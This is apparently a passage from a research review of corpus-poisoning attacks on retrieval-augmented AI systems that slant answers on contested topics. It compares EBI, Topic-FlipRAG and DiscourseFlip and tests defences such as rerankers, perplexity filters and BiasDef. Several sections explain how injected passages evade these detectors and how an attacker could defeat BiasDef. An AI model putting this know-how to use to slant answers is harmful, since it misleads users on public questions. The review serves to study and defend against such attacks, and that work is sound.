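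With BGE, ten documents moved about 40 to 48 answers per topic, or four to five per document. Attacks opposing a topic moved around 50 answers per topic in both sport and politics, which was 47% of the answers in sport and 28% in politics. Gong and colleagues suggest that sport's smaller, more focused corpus makes it easier to dominate, but the number of questions could also explain the gap, since sports topics averaged 104 questions and political topics 197.

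These results probably overstate what would happen with a commercial chatbot. Both generators were open models altered to stop them refusing requests, and both had a standing instruction to treat the retrieved text as the absolute truth. The attacker also tuned the documents on the same questions used in the test. When software reworded the questions before retrieval, the share that brought up an injected document fell from 33% to 29%, so the attack doesn't depend on exact phrasing. Questions about points the attacker never considered would be a harder test.

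Some of the numbers don't fit together either. With BGE and Qwen3, an attack supporting the target moved 27% of answers in the intended direction, but the average stance moved by only 7.5%. With DPR, only 15% of answers moved in the intended direction, yet the average moved by 9.3%. Either many of the BGE answers moved in the opposite direction or one of the figures is wrong. For attacks on political topics, the paper reports two different shares of answers moved, 28% and 53%, with the same retrieval rate.

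### What each attack requires

The three routes ask different things of an attacker.

| | EBI | Topic-FlipRAG | DiscourseFlip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the corpus | Adds new passages | Edits existing documents | Adds or edits documents |
| Outside tools | A language model and an encoder | A language model and a public ranking model | Language models and a stand-in retriever |
| Injected documents | 1 to 10 per question | 5 per topic | 10 per topic |
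| Breadth | One question | Up to 40 similar questions | About 146 questions on related subjects |
| Text | Ordinary model-written prose | An existing document with up to 20% changed, plus ten tuned tokens | Dense model-written argument, with up to 100 tokens of ranking edits |

Wu and Saxena present the difference in access, shown in the first row, as EBI's main advantage over Topic-FlipRAG. This difference is smaller than it looks because an attacker who can't edit an article can often publish an altered copy elsewhere. They also say that Topic-FlipRAG requires subject expertise, but a language model does the editing and the attacker only has to specify which side to favor.

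EBI's text is the most natural, since none of it is there only to get the document retrieved. Software that measures text predictability has trouble telling Topic-FlipRAG's documents from clean ones, though a person might well notice the ten strange tokens in them. DiscourseFlip's documents are fluent but cram many subjects into a few hundred words.

DiscourseFlip's texts may also be the least factual. Topic-FlipRAG and FlippedRAG start from arguments published by ProCon, although Topic-FlipRAG's edits add material from a language model. Gong and colleagues describe DiscourseFlip as using "real factual evidence", but they tell the writing model to replace cautious wording with absolute claims, give it no sources and report no check of accuracy. Some of DiscourseFlip's effect could come from exaggeration, so the result is weak evidence about what true statements alone can do.

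Gong and colleagues also estimate that affecting 100 questions takes 500 documents with FlippedRAG, 23.8 with Topic-FlipRAG and 6.8 with DiscourseFlip. The DiscourseFlip figure is ten documents divided by 146 questions, so it counts every question the attacker targeted, whether or not the answer shifted. Shifting 100 answers would take about 21 to 25 documents with BGE embeddings and 50 to 57 with Qwen embeddings, and some of those answers would have shifted without the attack.

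The attacks cannot be reliably ranked by strength because each study uses its own scale. EBI reports changes in polarization score, FlippedRAG reports shares of thirty questions, Topic-FlipRAG reports average changes in either direction, and DiscourseFlip reports shares of answers that moved in the intended direction. Topic-FlipRAG and DiscourseFlip also define "ranking attack success rate" differently. Topic-FlipRAG counts documents that rose in the ranking, while DiscourseFlip counts questions for which a document reached the top five.

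The DiscourseFlip tests compare two of the attacks on the same measure, but not under equal conditions. To adapt Topic-FlipRAG, Gong and colleagues split each topic's questions into ten random groups and targeted each group with a document. Topic-FlipRAG works by finding what similar questions have in common, so random grouping removes much of its advantage. Its results with BGE and Llama 3.1 also vary within the paper, from 9% and 13% of answers shifted in one table to 13% and 20% in another. DiscourseFlip shifted 1.6 to 3 times as many answers as Topic-FlipRAG, depending on the table and the direction of the attack.

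### Whether a reranker stops them

Many deployed systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's candidates before they reach the generator. The usual kind processes the question and passage together instead of comparing their embeddings. This is slower, but it makes the reranker better at detecting passages that contain the right words without making much sense.

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this protects against attacks that plant false answers to factual questions. They injected five false passages per question. Contriever fetched 100 candidates, and MiniLM, a small reranker they had fine-tuned only on clean data, chose the final five. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the attacker's answer without and with the reranker.

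| Injected text | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the question (PoisonedRAG) | 73% → 35% | 47% → 24% | 73% → 35% |
| Plain false text with no help in ranking | 37% → 28% | 14% → 25% | 58% → 34% |
| Opens with the question and suits a reranker's preferences | 92% → 63% | 80% → 41% | 89% → 73% |

The reranker roughly halved PoisonedRAG's success rate. It did even better against some other attacks, reducing the success rate of one that presents the correct answer as outdated from 86% to 3% on Natural Questions. Yang, Liang and colleagues also add the question to every candidate passage before reranking. This may account for part of the protection, because it removes the advantage of a passage that already contains the question.

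Plainly written text lost less on Natural Questions and gained on MS MARCO, probably because the retriever had left many of the plain passages just outside the top five and the reranker moved them up for addressing the question. The attack in the bottom row exploits the same tendency. Its passages, like a well-written opinion piece about the tram, state the answer at once, sound authoritative and stay on the subject. They remained the most successful on all three datasets.

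Tests of stance attacks have used other kinds of reranking. When Gong and colleagues had DPR reorder Contriever's results, Topic-FlipRAG's retrieval success fell only slightly. They also tested DiscourseFlip against GRADA, which demotes passages that closely match the question but have little in common with the other candidates. The share of questions with an injected document in the top five fell from 63% to 41%, and the average shift in stance fell from 43% to 31%. These figures seem to come from the sports topics, where the attack was strongest.

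Wu and Saxena tested rerankers that favour variety as defences against EBI. Two of them, MMR and SMART, penalise passages that resemble each other. They cut the injected share of the top five by up to four-fifths, but also lost 42% to 65% of the relevant genuine passages. A third, BRRA, searches with several randomly altered versions of the question. In its worst case, it held injected passages to about a quarter of the top five but lost 98% of the relevant genuine ones, so most of what the generator received must have been irrelevant.

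Ordinary rerankers would therefore probably weaken FlippedRAG and Topic-FlipRAG more than EBI, because those two attacks depend on strings tuned to a different model. They might help EBI when its passages would otherwise fall just outside the top five. This prediction extrapolates from cases of false answers to factual questions, where a reranker can also favour a passage that gives the correct answer, whereas on whether Orrin should build a tram, it can rank passages only by relevance.

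## How one-sided evidence becomes a one-sided answer

The generator usually receives injected passages alongside others that nobody planted, and it may already be biased toward one side of the question. Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that injected passages still shift the answer, because they systematically varied the number and direction of their source-supported documents.

The researchers used their 210 questions on 42 public controversies. They added only documents supporting each topic's stated position to one copy of the corpus, and only documents opposing it to another. The retriever passed its top five documents to Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote a short answer.

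Their poisoning share for one topic is

r = n / (N + n)

where n is the number of injected documents and N is the number of documents arguing for or against the position that the corpus already held. The reported share is the average of r over the 42 topics. If a topic starts with 35 such documents, roughly the average here, and the attacker adds seven, r is 7/42, or 16.7%. The calculation ignores neutral encyclopedia pages on the topic, of which there were about ten each, and the rest of the roughly 52,000 documents in the corpus. At the highest dose, the attacker's 294 documents were 18.9% of the arguments on an average topic but only a little over half a percent of the corpus.

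### Larger doses and stronger leans

The table gives Claude's stance scores at each dose.

| Poisoning share | Injected documents per topic | Score, supporting documents injected | Score, opposing documents injected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 2 | +0.115 | −0.129 | 0.244 |
| 11.9% | 4 | +0.230 | −0.197 | 0.427 |
| 14.4% | 5 | +0.297 | −0.234 | 0.531 |
| 18.9% | 7 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 |

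A score of +0.373 means supporting answers outnumbered opposing ones by about 37 percentage points. The last column is the most useful because it doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. The difference grew by roughly 0.1 for each document injected per topic, with no sign of a threshold or of levelling off.

At the highest dose, Claude received an average of 1.74 injected documents out of five (35%) when the attacker supported the position, and 1.42 (28%) when the attacker opposed it. This minority was enough to produce a clear lean, whereas PoisonedRAG needed a majority of the retrieved texts for a very high success rate.

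If an answer's stance, on average, equals the average stance of the five documents, and the documents that the attacker pushes out were evenly divided, then replacing 1.74 of the five with supporting documents should raise the score by 0.35. Replacing 1.42 with opposing documents should lower it by 0.28. The actual changes from the clean score of +0.043 were +0.33 and −0.37. So the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the evidence, and perhaps by more when the attacker opposed the position.

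These averages don't show that each answer was a proportional blend. They could also arise if Claude ignored the injected document when there was only one but followed the injected documents when there were three. Breaking the scores down by the number of injected documents per question would distinguish these possibilities, but Yang and colleagues don't do this.

The balance of the documents seems to matter more than whether any were injected. When the defence selected documents from both sides, about one injected opposing document per question still reached Claude, but the score was +0.038.

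### The same documents in other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the highest dose with four other generators, keeping the retrieved documents the same.

| Generator | Score, supporting documents injected | Score, opposing documents injected | Difference | Unusable answers out of 210, supporting / opposing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.809 | 0 / 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.794 | 2 / 5 |
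| Kimi K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.788 | 1 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.698 | 1 / 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.413 | 18 / 9 |

Four of the five models responded about equally strongly. Gemma 4 responded less to opposing documents, which barely moved its score below zero. It also had the most unusable answers, mostly refusals and content-filter blocks. These can't explain the weak response, because counting all nine unusable answers in that test as opposing would change the score only from −0.095 to −0.13.

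Gemma may follow documents less closely than the other models, lean towards supporting the stated positions, or both. Such a lean would offset the effect of opposing documents and add to the effect of supporting ones. A score from an unpoisoned corpus would help to distinguish these explanations, but Yang and colleagues report one only for Claude.

Wu and Saxena found a similar pattern with a different measure. They gave identical passages to Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-4.1, and compared the polarization scores of the passages with those of the answers. Across 452 questions, all three models' answers tended to shift more when the retrieved passages shifted more. The shifts in the answers were similar in size across the models, so GPT-4.1 was not obviously more resistant than the two smaller models.

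The polarization score may partly measure writing style, so an answer could score like a passage just by borrowing its vocabulary. Yang and colleagues instead used a judge to code which side each answer took. Because the two studies' results agree, borrowed vocabulary is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### What the instructions ask for

The answers may lean one way partly because the generator is following instructions. Yang and colleagues told it not to refuse and to answer only from the documents. If all five documents oppose the tram, a model that follows these instructions has to write an answer against it. An assistant allowed to add its own knowledge could mention the shorter trip to the harbour.

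Yang and colleagues didn't test a looser version of these instructions. They did test a warning that the documents might be unbalanced, but the warning alone reduced the lean only slightly.

Wu and Saxena gave the model looser instructions. They asked it to weigh the arguments critically and form its own conclusion, and they didn't forbid outside knowledge. The answers still followed the passages, so the effect doesn't require a strict documents-only rule. But they also told the model not to just summarise the passages, which may have encouraged it to take a side. An instruction to describe the main arguments on both sides might give quite different results.

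Supplying documents can also make a model more willing to take a side. *MillStone* asked models to choose between two positions on 107 issues from ProCon. Without arguments in the prompt, Claude Opus 4 refused 83% of the time on gun control and more than 30% of the time on 19 issues. Its refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even equal numbers for each side. Opus 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may behave differently, but the result suggests that a model reluctant to give political opinions may become less so when it is given retrieved documents.

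Models also tend to follow supplied text on factual questions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied source at least 94% of the time, no matter how certain they had been of their own answer. This is an easy case for the attacker, though, because no other passage contradicts the source.

### The model's own leanings

A model can keep its original view even when all the evidence it reads supports the other side. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five open models three to seven short arguments for one side of each of 30 topics. In one version, the models read the arguments in a single paragraph and then had to answer a direct question with yes or no.

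| Model | Agreed with the arguments' side before seeing them | Agreed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 13% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 10% |

The changes are large, but four of the five models still didn't agree on most topics, even though they received no arguments for the other side. The starting point probably explains much of this. Llama 3.3 had answered "no" on 90% of the topics before it received any arguments. In Yang and colleagues' test, by contrast, Claude's clean answers were almost evenly split overall, although strong leans on individual questions may have cancelled out.

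The models' agreement depended on the content of the arguments, not just on the presence of a list of assertions before the question. When Cisneros-Velarde replaced the arguments with ones from other topics, agreement fell.

*MillStone* also found strong starting positions. In 39% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of the model's answers took the same side when it was given no arguments. The paper's "open-mindedness" score runs from 0 to 100 and counts a change only when the model's most common answer flips. Under its formula, a model that always sided with the majority of the arguments, and kept its original view when they were evenly split, would score about 17 to 33, depending on how divided its initial answers were. The five models tested on every issue scored only 5 to 7, so they often kept their original positions.

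But the averages hide some large reversals. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It supported removal every time when all the arguments favoured removal, and opposed it 97% of the time when they were all against. With a three-to-one mix, it sided with the majority 93% of the time when the majority favoured removal, but only 59% of the time when the majority opposed it.

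A single dissenting argument can also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when given only arguments against it. With one argument in favour added, it opposed the law 6.7% of the time. An attacker may therefore need to push out every opposing passage on some questions, while on others controlling a minority of the retrieved passages is enough.

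Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested the same contrast on yes-or-no questions with paragraphs from real web pages. Four models reversed 10% to 22% of their original answers when given an ordinary mix of paragraphs, and 63% to 68% when every paragraph opposed the original answer.

It is unclear whether larger models are harder to sway. Naphade concludes that they are, but the figures are inconsistent. Llama 3.1 70B's probability of answering "yes" reportedly moved by only 0.0074 on average, while the trend line fitted to ten models predicts about 0.12 for a model of that size. Llama's average probability was 0.681 before it received the evidence and 0.688 after, a difference close to 0.0074, so increases and decreases may have cancelled out in the reported figure. The same model reversed 12% of its answers, which would be surprising if its probabilities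 had hardly moved.

In *MillStone*, larger models in three families responded more strongly than smaller ones to a single dissenting argument. Gemma 4, a fairly small model, was the hardest to steer in Yang and colleagues' test. Size alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how easily an attacker can steer a system.

Training may matter more. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan and Fore, 2026) studied how models advise users who state their own position on a contested question. On public policy, three of six models adopted and amplified the user's position, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. In one of the most agreeable models, a simple classifier could still recover the model's own side from its internal activations with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. A model can evidently follow someone else's position while representing a different one internally. These experiments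 varied the user's opinion and not the documents, so a model that defers to users might not defer equally to retrieved passages.

Safety training on particular subjects may also help. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models misleading health documents and found that the models resisted them more on COVID-19 questions than on general health questions. They suggest that post-training explains the difference. Many of those documents contained falsehoods, which a model trained on COVID-19 misinformation could recognise, but it has less to recognise in statements that are true but selective.

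### Repetition and document order

A model may treat five versions of one argument as five pieces of evidence. Naphade showed four models paragraphs that argued against their original answers, using either distinct paragraphs or paraphrases of a single paragraph. The models reversed 63% to 68% of their answers when the paragraphs were distinct and 70% to 77% when they were paraphrases. On Llama 3.1 70B, distinct paragraphs worked better when there were only one or two, but paraphrases worked better as the number grew.

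Naphade attributes this to repetition, comparing it to people's tendency to believe statements they have heard before. That is plausible, but the two sets also differed in quality. The distinct paragraphs came from scraped web pages, and about three-quarters of the paragraphs in the dataset were labeled weak. One paragraph offered as evidence about diamond mining was only an academic reference. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases in clean prose, which may have been more persuasive than web fragments. A fairer test would have the same model rewrite the distinct paragraphs too.

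Repetition had less effect when the model started with one paragraph on each side. This is encouraging for systems that retrieve from a varied corpus, though the paraphrases remained stronger in some smaller models.

Asking a model what influenced it is not a reliable check. Naphade removed each document in turn to find the one that most affected Llama 3.1 70B's answer. When asked, the model identified that document on only 26% of 200 questions. Random guessing would succeed about 11% of the time, since a typical question came with about nine documents.

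Document order has a smaller effect. When Naphade gave Llama one paragraph for each side, putting the paragraph that agreed with Llama's original answer first made the model 3.5% more likely to keep that answer. If this means 3.5 percentage points and every changed answer moves from opposing to supporting, the stance score rises by 0.07. That is about a fifth of the shift in Claude's score at the highest dose, so order is unlikely to be the main explanation. The comparison is rough because it applies a result from one model given two paragraphs to another model given five documents.

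Even the direction of the order effect may vary. *MillStone* cites earlier work in which larger models favoured later evidence, and therefore randomised the order of its arguments. Yang and colleagues supplied the retriever's top five documents without shuffling them. If they kept the ranking order, an injected document that ranked first also came first in the prompt, which could have slightly increased its influence.

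### Persuasive style

The injected documents in these experiments were both one-sided and forceful, so some of their influence could come from style. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, isolated the effect of wording by expressing 3,462 false facts in 19 ways, such as an appeal to authority, a rumour or a command to remember something. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

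On average across 18 models, formal language, appeals to authority and commands were especially persuasive. Tentative wording and reports of someone else's belief were much less so. Models also accepted more false facts when the wording sounded like an adult talking to a small child.

These results come from single sentences about topics such as capital cities, and they may not carry over to whole documents. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites earlier findings that assertive wording increased models' reliance on a text in controlled tests but was almost uncorrelated with their use of real documents.

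An attacker could shift the answer even with text written in a flat, encyclopedic tone. Cisneros-Velarde used plain one-sentence arguments without rhetorical devices, and agreement still rose sharply. How much a more forceful tone adds is unknown. Yang and colleagues could measure it by rewriting their injected documents in neutral language while keeping every argument.

### How open the question is

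Wu and Saxena found larger shifts on open controversies than on Reddit discussions or on factual questions rewritten as open ones. Fewer of the passages written for these narrower questions took a clear side, so the generators received weaker evidence, and the smaller shifts don't show that they resisted it more. Reddit topics also had many more legitimate passages, which made it harder for the injected ones to fill the top five places.

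To isolate openness, an experiment would have to supply equally slanted passages for every question. *MillStone* comes closer because every issue had human-written arguments on both sides and no retriever chose between them. The models were most open to the arguments on education and law. One-sided arguments had no effect on some issues, and in a few cases they moved a model in the opposite direction. Llama 3.1 8B became 12 percentage points more favourable to a TikTok ban after receiving only arguments against it.

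A model can therefore almost always take the same side on an issue that people still debate. On 21 of the 107 issues, including whether golf is a sport, all the models tested on the full set almost always answered for the same side. The risk of steering depends on the model's starting position as well as on whether both sides have good arguments.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. Cisneros-Velarde's models often changed sides when asked directly whether something was bad. When the prompt instead stated that it was bad and asked the model to confirm with yes or no, nearly all the answers on the same topics were neutral, with or without the same one-sided arguments.

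### Framing without a change of side

Wu and Saxena didn't test their conjecture that framing alone is unlikely to shift beliefs. They let the framing of their passages vary freely, so no particular framing had a consistent advantage.

The conjecture concerns readers, but part of it can be tested on models, because a document's framing can reach readers only if it survives in the answer. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reports that when models summarised several news articles together, the summaries were closest in meaning to whichever article came first. The order changed the emphasis even though the articles were the same. A summary of Orrin's tram debate might dwell on journey times if the council's report came first and on lost trade if the shopkeepers' letter did, without taking a side in either case.

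Other studies show that models respond to framing in their instructions and questions. *DeFrame* (2026) found that positive and negative versions of a question produced substantially different levels of measured social bias. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which switching from a positive to a negative tone changed a model's decisions.

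These findings make it plausible that framing is a separate route for an attack, but they don't establish that such an attack would work. A direct test would use two sets of passages about the tram with the same facts and no verdict. One set would describe the 90 million as an investment in the harbour, and the other as a burden on taxpayers. Researchers would then compare the stance and wording of the answers and the space they gave to each side.

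## Detecting injected one-sided passages

An attacker and an honest columnist could write almost the same article against Orrin's tram, so a detector needs signals other than the argument itself, such as odd wording, an unusual pattern in the rankings, a missing fact or a sudden change in the system's answers. Researchers have tested most of these signals on false answers or planted instructions. Few have tested them on one-sided passages, and only Yang and colleagues report detection results for passages that people had checked against their sources.

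### Traces of tuning

Attacks that tune text to rank highly leave the clearest traces. A common test is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. Random characters have higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

In their appendix, Xue and colleagues explain that BadRAG's passages evade this test because GPT-2 scored each passage as a whole, and the string that gets a passage retrieved was too short to change the average much. Their other explanation, that the passages consist of natural language, is weaker because they also call the string "meaningless" and describe it as less fluent than the text after it.

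Suppose a ten-word string averages −10 per word on a predictability score, where lower means less predictable, and the 190 words after it average −3. The whole passage then averages −3.35, which looks normal. Scoring ten words at a time would expose the string and might also catch the ten tuned tokens in a Topic-FlipRAG document, but a passage from Epistemic Bias Injection (EBI) contains no such string.

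Fluent falsehoods also pass a perplexity test. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) flagged texts with higher perplexity than 90% of a clean sample. On Natural Questions, this missed every text that the black-box PoisonedRAG attack had injected.

The magnitude of a passage's embedding is another possible signal in systems that rank by dot product. Xue and colleagues found that magnitude didn't separate BadRAG's passages from clean ones. They argue that a passage aimed at a few related triggers doesn't need an embedding with a large magnitude. Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages did have unusually large magnitudes, so checking for them may still catch some attacks.

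Xue and colleagues had more success masking words in the question. The defender hides one word at a time and measures how far the question's similarity to the retrieved passage falls. Hiding a one-word trigger made the similarity to a BadRAG passage fall sharply, while hiding a word in a clean question had less effect. Hiding one word often failed for two-word triggers, because the remaining word was enough to retrieve the passage, but hiding two words at once worked.

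A defender doesn't know how long the trigger is, which makes it hard to choose how many words to hide. Hiding more words also lowers the scores of clean questions, so they start to overlap with those of triggered questions. The number of combinations to test also rises quickly. A ten-word question has 10 single words to hide, 45 pairs and 120 sets of three.

Masking may separate injected passages from honest ones less well for real questions than for test questions with an inserted trigger. If a resident asks whether Orrin should build a tram, "tram" is the subject, and masking it would also lower the question's similarity to honest articles about the tram. Masking also can't detect passages that match the whole question and don't depend on a trigger.

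### Defence tests on DiscourseFlip

Gong and colleagues tried a wider range of defences against DiscourseFlip, which spreads slanted documents across related subjects. One defence rewords each question before retrieval, which should weaken the effect of documents tuned to the original wording. Another is the GRADA reranker. The table gives the average shift in stance towards the attacker's target.

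| Attack | Original questions | Reworded questions | Without GRADA | With GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5.89% | 3.89% | 11.11% | 8.11% |
| UniC-RAG | 4.25% | 1.77% | 7.28% | 5.65% |
| Topic-FlipRAG | 10.23% | 6.41% | 16.67% | 15.20% |
| DiscourseFlip | 19.05% | 14.64% | 42.59% | 30.65% |

The shift without a defense differs between the two tests, probably because they used different topics, so only the proportional reductions are comparable. Rewording removed 23% of DiscourseFlip's shift, and GRADA removed 28%. Rewording did much better against UniC-RAG, removing 58%. The undefended figure for the rewording test is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports a shift of 30.02% for an undefended attack with an identical retrieval rate.

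GRADA works best when injected passages have little in common with the other candidates. Several passages making the same case about the tram would resemble one another and share a subject with the honest articles. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that graph-based filters and outlier filters may miss slanted documents. They didn't test this, but GRADA's modest effect on DiscourseFlip is consistent with it.

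Gong and colleagues also computed embeddings by averaging over three copies of the text, each with random words hidden. Hiding more words substantially weakened the other attacks, but DiscourseFlip remained effective, as one would expect if its relevance comes from the whole text rather than a few tuned words. Perplexity exposed only UniC-RAG, whose documents contain planted instructions. The perplexity of DiscourseFlip's documents largely overlapped with that of clean ones.

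In another test, a model rewrote every retrieved passage in neutral language. This almost eliminated UniC-RAG's effect because it removed the instructions, but it weakened the other attacks only a little. This suggests that loaded wording wasn't the main cause of the slant, since the arguments and choice of facts remained.

The researchers told the generator to stay neutral on a protected topic. DiscourseFlip still kept about 60% of its coverage (the share of answers it moved) and 45% of its average shift. Many of the affected questions were about related subjects and didn't trigger the protection. An operator who protects the word "tram" could therefore miss slanted answers about parking or council debt.

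### Why voting can strengthen a slant

Gong and colleagues didn't test defences based on voting, because they expected these to favour whichever side had a majority. In RobustRAG, a voting defence that Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, the generator answers from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers, keeping what recurs. If four passages give the right year for a treaty and one gives a false year, the system drops the false year. On a contested question, the same procedure can remove the side with fewer passages.

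Suppose an attacker supplies 35% of the retrieved passages, about the highest share in Yang and colleagues' main experiment, and the rest are split evenly between the two sides. The attacker's side then has 67.5% of the passages. If answers reflected the passages in proportion, the average stance score would be 0.35 in the attacker's direction. If the system instead took a majority vote among five passages drawn at random, the attacker's side would win about 80% of the time, and the average score would be about 0.60.

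This simplified calculation does not test RobustRAG, but it shows why a defence against false facts can make slanting worse. Voting would suppress the attacker's slant only if the honest passages already leaned clearly the other way, and it would then suppress honest dissent too.

### BiasDef

Wu and Saxena designed a defence called BiasDef that uses slant itself as a signal. They reason that an EBI attacker needs passages that are both highly relevant and consistently slanted, so the most relevant passages should have a different pattern of slant from the rest. BiasDef works in four steps:

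1. The retriever fetches 20 candidate passages, four times as many as the generator will receive.
2. The system gives each candidate a relevance score, which is its cosine similarity to the question, and a polarization score.
3. The system tries many relevance cut-offs. For each one, it compares the polarization scores below the cut-off with those above it. It chooses the cut-off where the two groups differ most.
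4. The system discards the more relevant group and gives the generator the five most relevant passages that remain.

To compare the groups, BiasDef turns each group's polarization scores into a smooth distribution and calculates the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

difference = Σ L(y) × log [L(y) / R(y)]

L(y) is the proportion of less relevant passages with a slant near y, and R(y) is the same proportion among the more relevant passages. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge.

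A simpler version that compares averages shows how this works. Suppose the system retrieves eight passages about the tram, and the last three are injected.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Polarization score | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 |

A cut-off between passages 5 and 6 gives averages of 0.04 and −0.8, a gap of 0.84. Moving the cut-off down by one passage puts an honest passage among the injected ones and narrows the gap to 0.55, while moving it up by one puts an injected passage among the honest ones and narrows the gap to 0.70. The gap is largest at the true boundary, so the system discards exactly the three injected passages.

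In Wu and Saxena's tests, BiasDef reduced the shift in answers on the open controversies in Wiki-Balance by a factor of 5.1 with Llama 3, 6.3 with DeepSeek-R1 and 8.6 with GPT-4.1. The factor was 4.9 on HotpotQA and 2.5 on Reddit discussions. The filter added about half a second per question.

These figures probably overstate how well the defence works, because the same polarization score guides the filter and measures the result. BiasDef also apparently derives the direction of slant from the candidates. The genuine candidates in Wiki-Balance were encyclopedia pages, while the injected ones were persuasive articles by a single model, so the direction could partly reflect style. Genuine opinion columns would be a harder test. The injected passages may also not have been entirely accurate. WikiCheck, the automated fact-checker that Wu and Saxena used, was inconclusive on more than two-thirds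 of the sentences, though it rated most of the rest as supported.

The averages also hide some serious failures. With ten injected passages per question, injected passages still filled 20% of the top five places after BiasDef's filtering. Wu and Saxena report that BiasDef removed every injected passage from the top five for more than 70% of questions. If both figures describe the same test, injected passages filled an average of at least two-thirds of the top five places for the remaining questions. A method with a single cut-off could easily fail this way, since one badly placed cut-off can let through a whole group of passages.

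### When BiasDef's assumptions fail

Wu and Saxena prove that BiasDef makes no errors if every injected passage is more relevant than every honest one and the system knows the true distributions of slant. In practice, the system must estimate those distributions from a small number of candidate passages. Their bound on the resulting error shrinks as the number of candidates to the power of −2/5, so halving the bound would take nearly six times as many candidates, or about 113 instead of 20.

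If injected and honest passages overlap in relevance, some errors remain however many candidates there are. The paper's own attack produced this overlap on Wiki-Balance, where 10% to 12% of the injected passages were slanted but failed to outrank the honest ones.

BiasDef chooses a cut-off and discards the passages above it even when there is no attack. In the tram example, suppose three honest passages with scores of 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3 replace the injected ones. The largest gap is only 0.31, but the simplified filter still discards the most relevant passage. The published algorithm has no minimum difference below which it keeps all the passages.

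Wu and Saxena tested BiasDef on Wiki-Balance, using recall to measure how well relevant honest passages fill the top five results. With no attack, BiasDef lowered recall by one-eighth, from 0.64 to 0.56. That loss may be acceptable during a heavy attack, since with ten injected passages recall was 0.49 with BiasDef and close to zero without it. But if attacks are rare, most users get lower recall and no benefit.

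A milder slant is harder to detect. Wu and Saxena argue that it also has less effect on answers, so the attacker faces a trade-off. This is plausible, but their simulated attacker always started from the passages with the most extreme scores, so the tests don't show how much slant would go unnoticed. An attacker who can reach millions of readers might be satisfied with a small shift in the answers they get.

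They also think an attacker would need precise knowledge of the honest passages to escape this trade-off, and couldn't get it without access to the corpus. But if the system searches the open web, the attacker can find many of the same passages with an ordinary search engine. If the attacker's passages then ranked just below the honest ones, the largest difference in slant could still fall between the two groups, and BiasDef would then discard the honest group because it was more relevant.

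The same thing could happen when the evidence favours one side. Suppose the most relevant passages about a vaccine's safety are reviews of clinical trials that strongly support it, while less relevant passages discuss side effects and public debate. The two groups differ in slant, so BiasDef could discard the reviews. If all the passages lean equally in one direction, there is no real boundary between groups, and the cut-off depends mostly on chance.

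### Half-truths and omissions

BiasDef compares retrieved passages with one another, but recognising an omission requires some idea of what a fuller account would include. Checking claims one by one doesn't provide that idea, and some methods exclude it by design. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) counts missing context as a problem only if adding it would change a claim's verdict from true to false, or the reverse.

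Flagging an omission only when the missing fact would change the verdict on a statement is sensible for a fact-checker, but it misses most half-truths. Suppose a passage correctly states that building the tram would close Orrin's main street for two years, but omits that the town will close the street for those two years anyway to replace the sewers. Adding this fact wouldn't change the verdict on the statement, but the statement would lose most of its force as an argument against the tram.

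Other researchers look for omissions directly. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) presents OmiGraph, which compares an article with related news to work out what the article omits and why. In an example about a threat to withhold public safety money from Chicago, OmiGraph inferred that the writer wanted to obscure the context of the city's position on immigration and law enforcement. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a method that writes out the missing fact, so the detector can use the fact itself rather than only a label for the type of omission.

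This is closer to what a RAG operator needs, but both methods are designed to detect misinformation. Doing well at that doesn't show that they can identify an accurate passage that omits the other side. If the related articles come from the poisoned corpus, the attacker may also have crowded out the ones containing the missing fact. OmiGraph can use a language model to simulate the related news instead. That might work for a famous controversy, but a model's training data is unlikely to cover Orrin's sewers.

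A model could also rate how misleading a passage is, but it may flag far too many accurate ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of GPT-5.4 mini on claims rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. At one threshold, the model flagged 92.3% of the false and mostly false claims, but also 47.8% of the true and mostly true ones. At those rates, about 91% of the flagged claims would be true in a corpus where 95% of claims were true.

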